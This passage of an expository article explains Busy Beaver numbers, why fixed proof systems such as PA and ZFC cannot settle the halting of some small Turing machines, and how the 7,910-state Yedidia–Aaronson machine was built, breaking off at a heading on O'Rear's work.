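# Small Turing machines whose halting a fixed proof system cannot settle

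## Turing machines, Busy Beaver numbers and formal proof systems

Mathematicians can try to prove from a list of axioms that a particular computer program will eventually stop, or that it will run forever. A single fixed list can settle this for every very small program, but theorems that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 and Alan Turing in 1936 imply that from some size onward it cannot settle every case, however carefully mathematicians choose the axioms. Those theorems don't specify the size. Computer scientists began looking for it only in the 2010s, measuring programs by the number of states in a Turing machine. By November 2026 they had narrowed the point at which ordinary set theory first fails to somewhere between 6 and 215 states.

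### The machine model

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, compared a person doing a calculation to a machine with a finite number of "conditions". A tape divided into squares runs through the machine. At each move, the machine scans one square and may change its symbol, shift one square left or right, and enter another condition. The current condition and the scanned symbol determine the move. Turing contended that these operations include all those used in computing a number. Later writers called the conditions "states".

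The measure of size comes from Tibor Radó, who introduced the Busy Beaver game in 1962. Under Radó's conventions, which Michel (2017) sets out in *The Busy Beaver Competition*, the tape is infinite in both directions, the head must move left or right at every step, and an n-state machine has n states plus a halt state. The machine uses two tape symbols, 0 and 1, and starts in state A on a tape of all 0s. Since the input never varies, each machine has only one run, which either halts or goes on forever.

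The program of such a machine is a table with 2n entries, one for each pair of state and symbol. An entry either halts the machine or gives a symbol to write (2 choices), a direction (2 choices) and a next state (n choices). Each entry therefore has 4n + 1 possible values, so there are (4n + 1)²ⁿ different machines with n states.

For n = 1 there are 25 machines, and whether each one halts is easy to work out by hand. Five halt on the first step. The other 20 write a symbol, move one square, read another 0 and repeat this forever.

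Two states already allow something less obvious. No two-state machine that halts runs for longer than the one with this program:

| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | write 1, move left, go to A | halt |

Aaronson traces the machine's run in his survey *The Busy Beaver Frontier*. The whole run fits on four squares of tape. Bold type marks the square under the head.

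| Step | What happens | Tape afterwards | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | | 0 0 **0** 0 | A |
| 1 | A reads 0, writes 1, moves right | 0 0 1 **0** | B |
| 2 | B reads 0, writes 1, moves left | 0 0 **1** 1 | A |
| 3 | A reads 1, leaves it, moves left | 0 **0** 1 1 | B |
| 4 | B reads 0, writes 1, moves left | **0** 1 1 1 | A |
| 5 | A reads 0, writes 1, moves right | 1 **1** 1 1 | B |
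| 6 | B reads 1 and halts | 1 **1** 1 1 | halt |

### Busy Beaver numbers

The Busy Beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting n-state machine takes. The halting step counts, so the machine above shows that BB(2) is at least 6. To show that BB(2) is exactly 6, someone must also check that every two-state machine still running after six steps will run forever, which is nearly all of the work.

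Many authors write S(n) for the same number. Radó also studied Σ(n), the largest number of 1s that a halting n-state machine leaves on its tape. The two-state machine leaves four 1s.

Mathematicians know five Busy Beaver values. Radó and Shen Lin proved those for two and three states in the 1960s, and Allen Brady published a proof for four states in 1983. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves the value for five states, and a computer has checked the proof line by line.

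| States | Number of machines | BB(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1 |
| 2 | 6,561 | 6 |
| 3 | 4,826,809 | 21 |
| 4 | 6,975,757,441 | 107 |
| 5 | 16,679,880,978,201 | 47,176,870 |

A person who knows BB(n) can determine whether any n-state machine halts by running it for BB(n) steps. If it is still running, it has run longer than every n-state machine that halts, so it will never halt. *At the Limits of Computability* (2026) says the number gives "a universal halting criterion" for all machines of that size. For five states, this means running the machine for 47,176,870 steps, which takes a modern computer very little time.

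Aaronson points out that the procedure also works with any number larger than BB(n), because running a machine for extra steps doesn't change the result. No computer program can therefore output BB(n), or even an upper bound on it, for every n. Such a program could be used to decide which machines halt, and Turing proved that no program can do that for all machines. Conversely, someone who knew which n-state machines halt could find BB(n) by running only those machines until they halt and taking the length of the longest run.

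Small machines can also encode well-known mathematical problems. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that tests these even numbers in turn and halts if it finds a counterexample. The machine runs forever exactly when the conjecture is true. Knowing BB(25) would therefore reduce the conjecture to a finite computation, although no physical computer could finish it.

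### Formal theories and proofs

A formal theory has a precise grammar for writing statements, a list of axioms, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. Fenner (2007), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem for Computer Users*, gives the associative law (x + y) + z = x + (y + z) as a typical axiom. The usual rule of derivation is modus ponens, which derives "B" from "A" and "if A then B".

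A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) credits this definition to David Hilbert. Suppose a theory has the axioms "6 is even" and "if 6 is even, then 36 is even". The two axioms followed by "36 is even" make a three-line proof. A program can check this proof just by comparing strings of symbols, without using the meaning of "even". Fenner estimates that a good student could write such a checker in a few weeks.

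Peano Arithmetic (PA) is the standard theory of the natural numbers. Its axioms include rules for adding and multiplying, such as n + 0 = n and n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1. They also include induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. For example, PA proves by induction that 0 + n = n for every n. The case n = 0 is an instance of the first rule, and if 0 + n = n, then 0 + (n + 1) = (0 + n) + 1 = n + 1.

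PA is a theory of natural numbers, so statements about Turing machines have to be encoded as statements about numbers. One number can encode a machine's state, head position and tape contents at a given step, and another can encode a finite list of these configurations. "Machine M halts" then becomes the statement that some number encodes a complete run of M that ends in a halt.

Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF) is much stronger than PA. Its objects are sets, and it builds the numbers out of them, with 0 as the empty set, 1 as the set containing 0, and 2 as the set containing 0 and 1. One of its axioms provides an infinite set, and PA has no counterpart to that axiom. ZFC is ZF with the axiom of choice. Given infinitely many pairs of socks, for instance, that axiom guarantees a set with exactly one sock from each pair. Aaronson calls ZFC "the usual foundation for mathematics" in *The 8000th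 Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*. Gödel's later work on set theory implies that the axiom of choice makes no difference to what can be proved about whether machines halt, so the smallest machines whose halting ZF and ZFC cannot settle are the same size.

### Consistency, soundness and independence

A theory T is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent theory is useless, because under the ordinary rules of logic every statement follows from a contradiction. Con(T) is the statement that T is consistent. Hardly any mathematician doubts Con(PA) or Con(ZFC).

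Soundness is a stronger condition than consistency. Here, a theory is sound if it proves no false statement about whether a machine halts. For example, suppose a machine checks the proofs of PA one by one and halts if it finds a contradiction. PA is consistent, so the machine runs forever. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove this, so adding the false axiom "this machine halts" to PA produces no contradiction. The resulting theory is consistent but unsound, because it proves that the machine halts.

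For any given step, the enlarged theory can also prove that the machine has not halted by then. It remains consistent because the false axiom does not specify a halting step. Gödel used a stronger condition, ω-consistency, that rules out such theories. Avigad (2005), in *Incompleteness via the halting problem*, shows that an ω-consistent theory cannot prove that a machine halts while refuting each candidate for its halting run individually.

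A statement is independent of T if T can neither prove nor refute it. Aaronson mentions Goodstein's theorem as an example for PA. The theorem says that a certain process on whole numbers reaches 0 from every starting number, though the numbers may at first grow enormously. ZF proves the theorem and PA does not. PA can prove that the process reaches 0 from any particular starting number, by carrying out the calculation, but it has no single proof that covers them all. A statement about a single machine can also be independent. In 2016 Adam Yedidia and Aaronson built a machine with just under 8,000 states that ZFC cannot prove to run forever, if ZFC is consistent.

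### Why only a machine that runs forever can escape proof

Proving that a machine halts is very different from proving that it doesn't. If a machine halts, its run is a finite list like the six-step table above, and each line follows from the previous one by a single entry in the program. That list is in effect a proof that the machine halts. To check it, Avigad needs only Robinson arithmetic, a weak theory with rules for addition and multiplication but no induction. Any consistent theory that includes Robinson arithmetic proves "this is a complete halting run of machine M" exactly when that is true.

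No part of a run can prove in the same way that the machine never halts, because after a billion steps it might still stop on the next one. A proof has to give a reason that covers all the steps at once. For the 20 non-halting machines with one state, the reason is that the head is always on a fresh 0 and the program responds to a 0 by moving to another fresh 0. Proofs for larger machines usually work similarly, by finding a property that the starting tape has, that every step preserves, and that no halting position has. The property may be hard to find, and a given theory may be unable to prove that every step preserves it.

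If a sound theory such as PA leaves a machine's halting unsettled, the machine runs forever, because if it halted, PA would prove it. A proof that a machine's halting is independent of PA therefore also shows that the machine never halts, by an argument that cannot be carried out in PA. Similarly, Goldbach's conjecture can be independent of PA only if it is true. If it were false, some even number would be a counterexample, and PA could verify this by trying all the smaller primes.

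The asymmetry also means that a sound theory can settle every n-state machine exactly when it can prove the value of BB(n). If it settles every machine, it can follow each halting machine to its end, compare the running times and prove the value. Conversely, if it proves that BB(n) equals some number k, it can check which machines are still running after k steps and conclude that those never halt. Since a theory can settle every machine that halts, any machine it cannot settle must run forever.

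### Provable in principle and provable in practice

"Provable" here means that a proof exists, however long it is. The value of BB(6) was still unknown in November 2026, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, a page that the online Busy Beaver community maintains. The longest-running six-state machine known to halt takes more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps. The double arrow stands for a tower of powers, so 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power 10¹⁰, or a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. A number of size 10↑↑4 already has far more digits than the universe has atoms, according to Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math*. A step-by-step proof that the six-state machine halts therefore exists, but it is too long for anyone to write down.

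Researchers know that the machine halts because a much shorter proof exists. They look for patterns on the tape, prove general rules of the form "from this pattern the machine always reaches that one", and then reason with those rules. Each rule can cover an enormous number of steps. *An Intuitionistic Glance at Primes* (2025) defines a system without this shortcut, in which a proof of halting must list every configuration from the first to the last. In that system, proofs for n-state machines sometimes need at least BB(n) lines.

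A stronger theory can shorten these proofs, but even in ZFC they cannot all be short. Suppose there were a computable function f such that every halting n-state machine had a ZFC proof of halting no longer than f(n). A program could then check every proof up to that length. If ZFC is sound, a machine would halt exactly when one of those proofs showed that it does, so the program would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. So for any computable function f, there is a halting machine with some number of states n whose shortest ZFC proof of halting is longer than f(n).

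Long proofs also matter for non-halting, because a machine that nobody has proved to run forever may just need a long proof. Aaronson lists a 744-state machine that halts exactly if the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is false. The hypothesis went unproved for more than 160 years, so nobody could say whether such a machine would halt. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced a proof of the hypothesis with the AI model Claude, so the machine runs forever. The proof is 17 million lines long in the proof-checking language Lean. Linford (2026) reported in *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude* that volunteers certified it within a day.

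## Why every fixed proof system fails at some machine size

For every usable theory, such as PA or ZFC, some machines run forever but the theory cannot prove that they do. One argument for this starts from Turing's theorem that no program solves the halting problem. Another builds a particular machine and applies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem to it.

Both arguments apply to any theory T that meets two conditions. T must include basic arithmetic (PA is enough), so that it can prove what a machine does at each step. A program must also be able to list T's theorems, for example by generating every string of symbols in order of length and keeping those that are proofs. Michel calls the existence of such a list the main requirement.

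The claim would be false without the second condition. A theory could take as its axioms all the true statements of the form "machine M halts" or "machine M never halts". It would settle whether each machine halts, but no program could recognise its axioms, so nobody could check a proof in it.

### A complete theory would solve the halting problem

A solution to the halting problem would be a program that correctly determines whether any given machine halts. Riebel (2023), in *The Undecidability of BB(748)*, gives the usual proof that no such program exists. It is easiest to begin with machines that start with input on the tape. Suppose each machine has a number, and a program H correctly determines whether each machine halts on each input.

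We can now build a machine G that takes the number of a machine M as input. G uses H to check whether M halts when given its own number. G loops forever if H outputs "yes" and halts if H outputs "no".

When G runs on its own number, it halts if H outputs "no" and runs forever if H outputs "yes", so H is wrong either way. H therefore cannot exist. The result extends to machines that start on a blank tape, because a machine can use extra states to write its own input first.

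Suppose a sound theory T settled every machine. A program could then find out whether any machine M halts by searching T's proofs for one that ends in "M halts" or "M never halts". The search would always finish because T settles M, and the answer would be correct because T is sound. The program would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So T leaves some machine unsettled, and that machine runs forever, because whenever a machine halts, T can prove that it does.

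Michel uses a slightly different search, which does not rely on T's proofs that machines halt. It builds two lists at the same time:

- The first list contains the machines that halt. The program runs machine 1 for one step, then machines 1 and 2 for two steps each, then machines 1 to 3 for three steps each, and so on. It adds a machine to the list when the machine halts.
- The second list contains the machines that T proves never halt.

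If T could prove non-halting for every machine that runs forever, each machine would eventually appear on one of the lists, and the program would again solve the halting problem.

This version assumes only that T is consistent. If M halted, T could prove it from the finite record of M's run, so a proof in T that M never halts would make T inconsistent. Any machine that a consistent theory proves to run forever therefore does run forever, although a consistent theory can also prove that a machine halts when it never does.

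The argument also applies beyond Turing machines. *Gödel Incompleteness Revisited* states it for any set of numbers that a program can list but for which no program can decide membership. For every sound theory, some number lies outside the set, but the theory cannot prove that it does. *Curious Properties of Free Hypergraph C\*-Algebras* (Fritz, 2018) applies the same connection to algebra, showing that if ZFC is consistent, there are finite diagrams for which it cannot settle whether a certain algebra built from the diagram is zero.

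### A machine that searches for a contradiction

The second argument uses a specific machine, C_T, which lists the theorems of T and halts if it finds 0 = 1. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including 0 = 1, so C_T halts exactly when T is inconsistent.

Assume that T is consistent, so that C_T runs forever. T can prove that C_T would find any contradiction in T and halt. If T could also prove that C_T never halts, the two proofs together would give a proof of Con(T). By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so T cannot prove that C_T never halts.

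T must be able to prove the connection between the machine and Con(T). Aaronson shows why with a trick example, a one-state machine "defined" to halt on its first step if a certain set theory is inconsistent and to run forever otherwise. If the theory is consistent, this description picks out an ordinary machine that moves along the tape forever, and even PA can prove that this machine never halts. The theory cannot prove that the machine's behaviour depends on the theory's consistency. A real example therefore needs an explicit program and a proof of what it does.

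### A machine that searches for a proof about itself

Michel also describes a machine D that lists the theorems of T and halts if it finds the theorem "D never halts". D can refer to itself because a program can contain instructions for reconstructing its own text, as programs that print their own source code do. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem is the general form of this result.

If T proves "D never halts", D eventually finds that proof and halts. The record of D's run then gives a proof in T that D halts, so T is inconsistent. A consistent T therefore has no proof of "D never halts", so D searches forever and the statement is true.

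This argument leads to a proof of Gödel's second theorem, which it did not use. The last paragraph shows that if T is consistent, D never halts. That reasoning is elementary enough to formalize in T, so T proves "if Con(T), then D never halts". If T also proved Con(T), then by modus ponens it would prove "D never halts", which a consistent T cannot do.

The laborious part is checking that T can carry out the reasoning, including the step from "D halts" to "T proves that D halts". Gödel only sketched this part for his own system. According to Riebel, Gödel announced a continuation of the paper that never appeared.

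Riebel instead uses a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Under this theorem, if T proves "if T proves A, then A", then T proves A. Let A be 0 = 1. If T proved Con(T), it would prove that 0 = 1 has no proof in T, and therefore "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove 0 = 1.

A third machine, between C_T and D, looks for a proof in T of Gödel's unprovable sentence, which states that it has no proof in T. Michel (2004), in *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers*, points out that from C_T to D, the formula the machine looks for becomes more complicated, while the theorem needed to show that the machine works becomes more elementary. A person who wants a machine with few states has reason to prefer the simple formula 0 = 1 and rely more on Gödel's theorem to show that the machine works.

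### What consistency is not enough for

If T is consistent, it cannot prove that C_T or D runs forever. For their halting to be independent of T, T must also be unable to prove that they halt. If T is sound, it cannot prove this, because neither machine halts.

A consistent but unsound theory can prove the false statement that its own machine halts. Let U be PA together with the false axiom "C_PA halts", where C_PA is the machine that searches for a contradiction in PA. U is consistent, as the previous section explained, so C_U never halts. But any contradiction in PA would also be a contradiction in U, so U proves that C_U halts. Fritz shows that Gödel's ω-consistency, which is weaker than soundness, is enough to prevent a theory T from falsely proving that C_T halts.

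In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser found a way to make the argument work assuming only that T is consistent. In terms of machines, his idea is to build a machine R that lists T's theorems until it finds either "R halts" or "R never halts". R then halts if it found "R never halts" and loops forever if it found "R halts".

If T proved "R never halts", R would find the proof and halt, and T could also prove that R halts. If T proved "R halts", R would find the proof and enter its infinite loop, and T could also prove that R never halts. T would be inconsistent in both cases. A consistent T therefore proves neither statement, and R searches forever.

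Fritz reaches the same conclusion through a related theorem of Kleene's, and notes that this proof is constructive, unlike the one based on the halting problem. In 2016, a reader of Aaronson's blog pointed out that ZFC could in principle be consistent and still prove falsely that the machine Yedidia and Aaronson had built halts. Aaronson agreed, and suggested building a machine on Rosser's pattern to remove the problem.

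### The threshold N_T

For a sound theory T, N_T is the smallest n for which T cannot prove the value of BB(n). Such an n exists because T cannot prove that C_T never halts. Let s be the number of states in C_T. If T proved that BB(s) = L, it could also prove that C_T is still running after L steps, and therefore that C_T never halts. So T cannot prove the value of BB(s), and N_T is at most s.

N_T is also the number of states in the smallest machine that T cannot settle, because a sound theory proves the value of BB(n) exactly when it settles every n-state machine, as the previous section showed. Consistency alone is not enough for this equivalence. The theory U "settles" C_PA by proving the false statement that it halts, but U cannot prove how many steps C_PA takes to halt, because C_PA never halts.

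If T fails at n states, it also fails at every larger size. Adding a state that no instruction leads to turns an n-state machine into an (n + 1)-state machine that behaves the same way, and T can prove that it does. So if T settled every machine with n + 1 states, it would also settle every machine with n states. If N_T is the smallest size at which T fails, then T proves the values of BB(1) through BB(N_T − 1) and none after that.

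Failure at n means only that T leaves at least one n-state machine unsettled. T still settles many machines above the threshold. For example, PA proves that a million-state machine runs forever if all its instructions move the head right and none of them halts.

When n is at least N_T, T cannot prove any upper limit on BB(n), however loose. Michel notes that if T cannot prove the true value L of BB(n), it also cannot prove "BB(n) < m" for any m above L. If it could, T could also prove whether each n-state machine halts, by tracing the machine's first m steps.

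T cannot avoid this limit by proving facts about groups of machines either. When a reader asked Aaronson whether ZF might prove that exactly one of two machines halts without settling either of them, he replied that a sound theory cannot do this. If exactly one halts, running both will eventually show which one, and T can then prove that it halts and that the other runs forever. For the same reason, T cannot prove how many n-state machines halt. If it could, all of them could be run until that number had halted, and T could then prove that the rest run forever.

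### Refuting every wrong value

T can still refute every wrong value of BB(n), one at a time. The two-state case shows how, although PA can also prove the correct value there, BB(2) = 6. To prove in PA that BB(2) is not 5, it is enough to simulate a machine that halts after six steps. To prove that it is not 7, it is enough to simulate all 6,561 two-state machines for seven steps and check that none halts on exactly the seventh.

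The same method works for every n. Let L be the true value of BB(n). If k is smaller than L, T refutes BB(n) = k by simulating the longest-running halting machine until it halts. If k is larger than L, BB(n) = k would require some n-state machine to halt on exactly step k, and T can refute this by simulating every n-state machine for k steps and checking that none does.

T can therefore refute BB(n) = k for every number k except L. But to prove that BB(n) = L, T must rule out every number greater than L in a single finite proof. When n is at least N_T, T has a proof for each of these numbers but no proof that covers them all. Similarly, PA proves each instance of Goodstein's theorem but not the theorem itself.

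Waiting for the machines to halt does not get around this. Suppose we run all the n-state machines in parallel and record the longest run among those that have halted. Once the last machine that will ever halt has done so, the record equals BB(n). But Aaronson explains in *Busy Beaver Updates* that "you won't know that you know the correct value", because other machines will still be running and nothing shows that they will never stop. Aaronson adds that ZFC proves every true statement of the form "BB(1000) is at least k", but it cannot prove the matching upper bound.

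### How a machine can "halt" after a nonstandard number of steps

The theory U proves that C_PA halts, but for each specific number n, it also proves that C_PA does not halt at step n. U is consistent even though these theorems look contradictory.

Logicians explain this with models. A model of a theory is a collection of objects for which all the theory's axioms are true. Gödel's completeness theorem, which is separate from his incompleteness theorems, says that every consistent theory has a model. A model of U must contain an object c that counts as the step at which C_PA halts. This c cannot be 0, 1, 2 or any other ordinary number, because for each of those numbers U proves that C_PA does not halt at that step. Logicians call such an object a nonstandard number.

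Riebel gives a simple example for Robinson arithmetic, the weak theory without induction. The "numbers" are expressions such as 3♢² + ♢ + 5, with ordinary numbers as coefficients, added and multiplied as in school algebra. The rules of addition and multiplication all hold. The ordinary numbers are the expressions without ♢, and ♢ is an extra number that counting up from 0 never reaches.

Nothing comes immediately before ♢ in this example, but PA proves by induction that every number except 0 has a predecessor, so the example is not a model of PA. PA does have nonstandard models, though. To construct one, we add to PA a new symbol c and the axioms "c is greater than 0", "c is greater than 1", "c is greater than 2" and so on. A proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of these axioms, and any finite set of them is true when c is a large enough ordinary number. The enlarged theory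 is therefore consistent and has a model, in which c is greater than every ordinary number. The numbers c − 1, c − 2 and so on are also nonstandard.

Induction in PA does not exclude c, because it covers only properties that the language of PA can express, and "is an ordinary number" is not one of them. 0 is an ordinary number, and n + 1 is ordinary whenever n is, so if PA could express this property, induction would prove that every number is ordinary. There would then be no nonstandard models, but such models exist.

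In a model of U, the supposed run of C_PA agrees with the real run at every ordinary step. It then continues through nonstandard steps, each following from the one before by the machine's program, until the machine "halts" at step c. No machine could carry out such a run, because taking one step after another would never reach c. In the ordinary sense, C_PA runs forever, so U is wrong about whether it halts.

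A sound theory T refutes every ordinary value of BB(n) except the true one, so in every model of T, BB(n) is either the true value or a nonstandard number. Two models can therefore differ on BB(n) only if at least one gives it a nonstandard value. This limits what nonstandard models can show about whether large Busy Beaver numbers have a definite value. Some people conclude from these models that they don't, and a commenter called dankane argued on Aaronson's blog that, for a formalist, BB(10,000) is a different number in different models of set theory.

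Aaronson rejected the formalist view. He argued that if there is no fact about whether a machine halts, there may be no fact about whether a statement has a proof, because a statement has a proof exactly when a program searching for one halts. Dankane replied that nobody can rigorously define the ordinary numbers, and that checking a proof takes only a finite calculation, which has the same result in every model. Aaronson answered that people must understand the ordinary numbers before they can use a formal system.

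Dankane's reply works for checking a proof that someone has already found, but less well for the claim that no proof exists, which is about a search that never ends. The formalist argument starts from such a claim, that ZFC cannot prove the value of BB(10,000). N_T also depends on claims of this kind, so anyone who treats it as a definite number has to accept that the question of whether a machine halts also has a definite answer.

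Fritz cites an argument by the mathematician Nik Weaver that even ZFC, and not just artificial theories such as U, might prove false halting theorems. Fritz considers the soundness of ZFC a natural assumption, and notes that it would follow if ZFC has a model whose natural numbers are the ordinary ones.

### Chaitin's theorem

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin found another route to incompleteness that involves program size from the start. In an early note, he measured the complexity of a string of 0s and 1s by the number of states that a machine with three tape symbols needs to produce it. Michel adapts the definition to two-symbol machines. The complexity of a number k is the smallest number of states in a machine that starts on a blank tape and halts with k 1s in a row on it. For example, the complexity of 4 is 2, because the two-state machine in the previous section leaves four 1s and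 no one-state machine does.

Only finitely many machines have c states or fewer, and each outputs at most one number, so all but finitely many numbers have complexity greater than c. But Chaitin's theorem shows that each consistent theory T has a limit c such that T cannot prove "the complexity of k is greater than c" for any particular number k.

Chaitin compares the proof to Berry's paradox, which concerns phrases such as "the smallest number that no phrase of under twenty words describes". That phrase has only eleven words, yet it seems to describe that number. The proof replaces descriptions with machines. Let P be a machine that searches the theorems of T until it finds one of the form "the complexity of k is greater than c", then writes k 1s and halts.

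P needs some states for the search and some to write the number c on its tape. The number of search states doesn't depend on c, and the number of writing states grows only with the number of digits in c, so P has fewer than c states once c is large enough. Suppose, for illustration, that the search takes 1,000 states and each binary digit of c takes 10 more. If c is 1,200, which has 11 binary digits, P has 1,110 states.

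Suppose that T proves "the complexity of k is greater than 1,200" for some k. P finds the first such theorem and outputs its k. A machine with 1,110 states has produced k, so the complexity of k is at most 1,110. T can also prove this bound from the steps of P's run, so T is inconsistent. A consistent T therefore has no such theorem.

The result also gives an upper bound on N_T. A machine writes at most one 1 per step, so if T proved BB(1200) = L, it could also prove that no halting machine with 1,200 states or fewer leaves more than L 1s. It would follow that the complexity of L + 1 is greater than 1,200. But T cannot prove that any number has complexity greater than 1,200, so it cannot prove the value of BB(1200). In this example, N_T is therefore at most 1,200.

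More generally, N_T is at most slightly larger than the number of states a machine needs to list the theorems of T and search through them. A theory with short axioms and simple rules must therefore fail at a fairly small machine size. A theory with many axioms may also fail at a small size. For example, adding a million true sums such as 2 + 2 = 4 to PA lengthens the list of axioms without settling any new machine.

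The machine C_T gives a similar bound, because it also consists mainly of a program that lists theorems. It searches for a simpler formula and doesn't have to store c, so it is usually smaller. Chaitin's argument has the advantage of not using Gödel's second theorem.

### Why the theorems give no useful number

All these bounds depend on the size of a machine that the proofs describe only in outline. Without building it, mathematicians can give only very generous estimates. George Boolos, John Burgess and Richard Jeffrey note in a textbook cited by Michel that Chaitin's limit for a standard theory is below 10↑↑10, a tower of ten 10s. This number also bounds N_T, but too loosely to narrow the search much.

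In 2016 Aaronson wrote that the abstract argument "still leaves us in the dark" about where failure begins. The argument did not rule out a threshold for ZF in the tens of millions of states or higher. Yedidia and Aaronson estimated that a direct search for contradictions in ZFC, written in the programming language they had designed for the purpose, would produce a machine with millions of states.

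Aaronson expected some computer scientists to object that the exact size is "merely a question of constants". In the same post, he compares the question to the origin of life. The laws of physics allow molecules that copy themselves, but the size of the smallest one affects whether life is likely to be common or rare in the universe. A threshold near 10 would mean that set theory cannot settle whether some very short programs halt. A threshold in the millions would leave open the possibility that this happens only with programs written to encode a whole theory.

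The threshold depends on the choice of machine or programming language, and a language designed for the purpose could make it look very small. Aaronson defends Radó's machines partly because they are so old that nobody can suspect researchers of adjusting the rules to get the result they wanted.

Starting on a blank tape also affects how many states the machine needs. Researchers have built very small universal Turing machines, which can simulate any other Turing machine, but these read a description of the other machine from the tape, so most of the complexity can go into the input. A machine that searches for proofs from a blank tape must encode the axioms, the rules of proof and the search in its states. To replace the abstract bound with a useful one, someone has to write that machine out in full and count its states.

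## How to build a machine whose halting set theory cannot settle

Yedidia (2015), in *A relatively small turing machine whose behavior is independent of set theory*, described the first explicit machine of this kind. It has 340,943 states, and ZFC cannot prove that it runs forever. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in a paper with the same title, reduced the number of states to 7,910, mostly by finding a better way to turn a program into states. Both machines test a statement about infinite graphs that the logician Harvey Friedman devised.

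### Choosing a statement to test

A machine can test a statement only if it could recognise a counterexample after a finite amount of work. Many famous independent statements fail this requirement. For example, the continuum hypothesis, which ZFC cannot settle, says that no infinite set is larger than the whole numbers but smaller than the real numbers, and no machine can check infinite sets one by one.

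Goodstein's theorem has a different problem. If the process never reached 0 from some starting number, a machine could follow it forever without reaching a step that showed the number was a counterexample.

Riebel also considers an equation with 31 unknowns that has a whole-number solution exactly when ZFC is inconsistent. A machine could try every possible solution in turn. But one of the equation's constants, which has to encode a search through ZFC's proofs, is probably gigantic.

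The consistency of a theory meets the requirement, because any proof of a contradiction is finite. Friedman's statement, which does not involve proofs, also meets it.

### Friedman's statement

The statement concerns graphs, which consist of points and edges that join some pairs of points. Each point is a set of at most k fractions. The graphs must be "order invariant", meaning that whether an edge joins two points depends only on the relative order of their numbers. For example, a rule could join two pairs of numbers whenever they interleave. It would join {1, 3} to {2, 4}, because 1 < 2 < 3 < 4, and {1, 50} to {7, 900}, because 1 < 7 < 50 < 900.

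According to the statement, for all positive whole numbers k, n and r, every graph of this kind contains a list of r points that meets these conditions:

- No edge joins any two points in the list, even if we add a shifted copy of each point. Shifting adds 1 to every number that isn't negative, so {−2, 0, 3} becomes {−2, 1, 4}.
- Certain initial parts of the list "reduce" larger families of points. A set of points X reduces a family Y if each point in Y either belongs to X or has an edge to a point of X that comes earlier in a fixed ordering.
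- Every number in the list is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are no larger than (8knr)!.

The last condition makes the statement testable. For any given k, n and r, only finitely many fractions have small enough numerators and denominators, so only finitely many points and graphs matter. A program can check them all, halt if the statement fails, and otherwise continue to the next k, n and r. The search is enormous even when k, n and r are all 1, because the limit on numerators and denominators is already 8!, or 40,320.

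The program is fairly short. Yedidia and Aaronson multiply all the fractions by a large common factor, so the program handles only lists of whole numbers. They expected a direct search for a contradiction in ZFC to produce a far larger machine, because it also needs formulas, variables, axioms and rules of proof.

### What the 7,910-state machine depends on

According to Friedman, the statement is true exactly when a theory called SRP (for "stationary Ramsey property") is consistent. SRP is ZFC with extra axioms about very large infinite sets. Set theorists generally believe SRP is consistent, but this is a stronger assumption than the consistency of ZFC.

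The result about the machine, which Yedidia and Aaronson call Z, therefore has two parts with different assumptions:

- If SRP is consistent, Z runs forever.
- If ZFC is consistent, ZFC cannot prove that Z runs forever. Such a proof would establish Con(SRP), and Con(ZFC) follows from that, which would contradict Gödel's second theorem.

The bound on N_ZFC needs both parts. If ZFC were consistent and SRP were not, Z would halt, and ZFC could prove this by tracing the run. Z would then not prevent ZFC from proving the value of BB(7910). When a reader raised this problem on Aaronson's blog, Aaronson called it "a nontrivial hole" and said that Friedman had promised to look for a statement equivalent to Con(ZFC) itself.

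A more basic weakness is that Friedman never published a proof of the equivalence with SRP, as BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* points out. Z also differs slightly from Friedman's manuscript, because he privately advised Yedidia and Aaronson to order the points differently. Readers can check the program, but they have to take Friedman's word for the equivalence.

### From a program to 7,910 states

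Thousands of states would be very hard to write by hand without mistakes, so Yedidia and Aaronson wrote the search in Laconic, a programming language that resembles Python or Java. A compiler translates the program into TMD, a simpler language in which each variable has its own tape, and then into a machine with one tape and two symbols.

The obvious way to do the last step is to replace every TMD instruction with its own group of states. This gives 340,943 states, and the groups all have much the same structure. The 2016 machine instead writes the TMD program on its tape and then interprets it, so one group of states handles every instruction. The machine has three parts:

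| Part | What it does | States |
|---|---|---|
| Initializer | sets up the variables on the tape | 389 |
| Printer | writes the program on the tape | 3,661 |
| Processor | reads the program and carries it out | 3,860 |

The program is 38,864 bits long, and a simple printer would need one state for each bit. But a state can hold more than one bit, because its instructions also specify which state comes next. Amir Ben-Amram and Holger Petersen found a way to use this extra capacity in 2002.

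In this method, the printer contains a chain of 3,534 data states. When a data state reads 0, it writes 1, moves right and goes to the next data state. When it reads 1, it writes 0, moves right and jumps to one of the last 2,048 data states. There are 2,048 possible 11-bit words, so the choice of destination encodes one word.

To recover the tenth word, for example, the machine puts a 1 on the tenth square and runs the chain from the beginning. The tenth data state reads the 1 and jumps. If the jump lands on the fifth-last data state, the rest of the chain writes five 1s. Another 127 states count these 1s, convert the number to binary and repeat the process for the next word.

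All this makes the machine very slow. Yedidia and Aaronson ran Z for ten trillion steps and it did not halt, but they don't consider this significant. They also used Laconic to build a machine that tests whether every square number is less than 5, and it took almost 2.9 billion steps to find the counterexample 9.

### O'Rear's direct search

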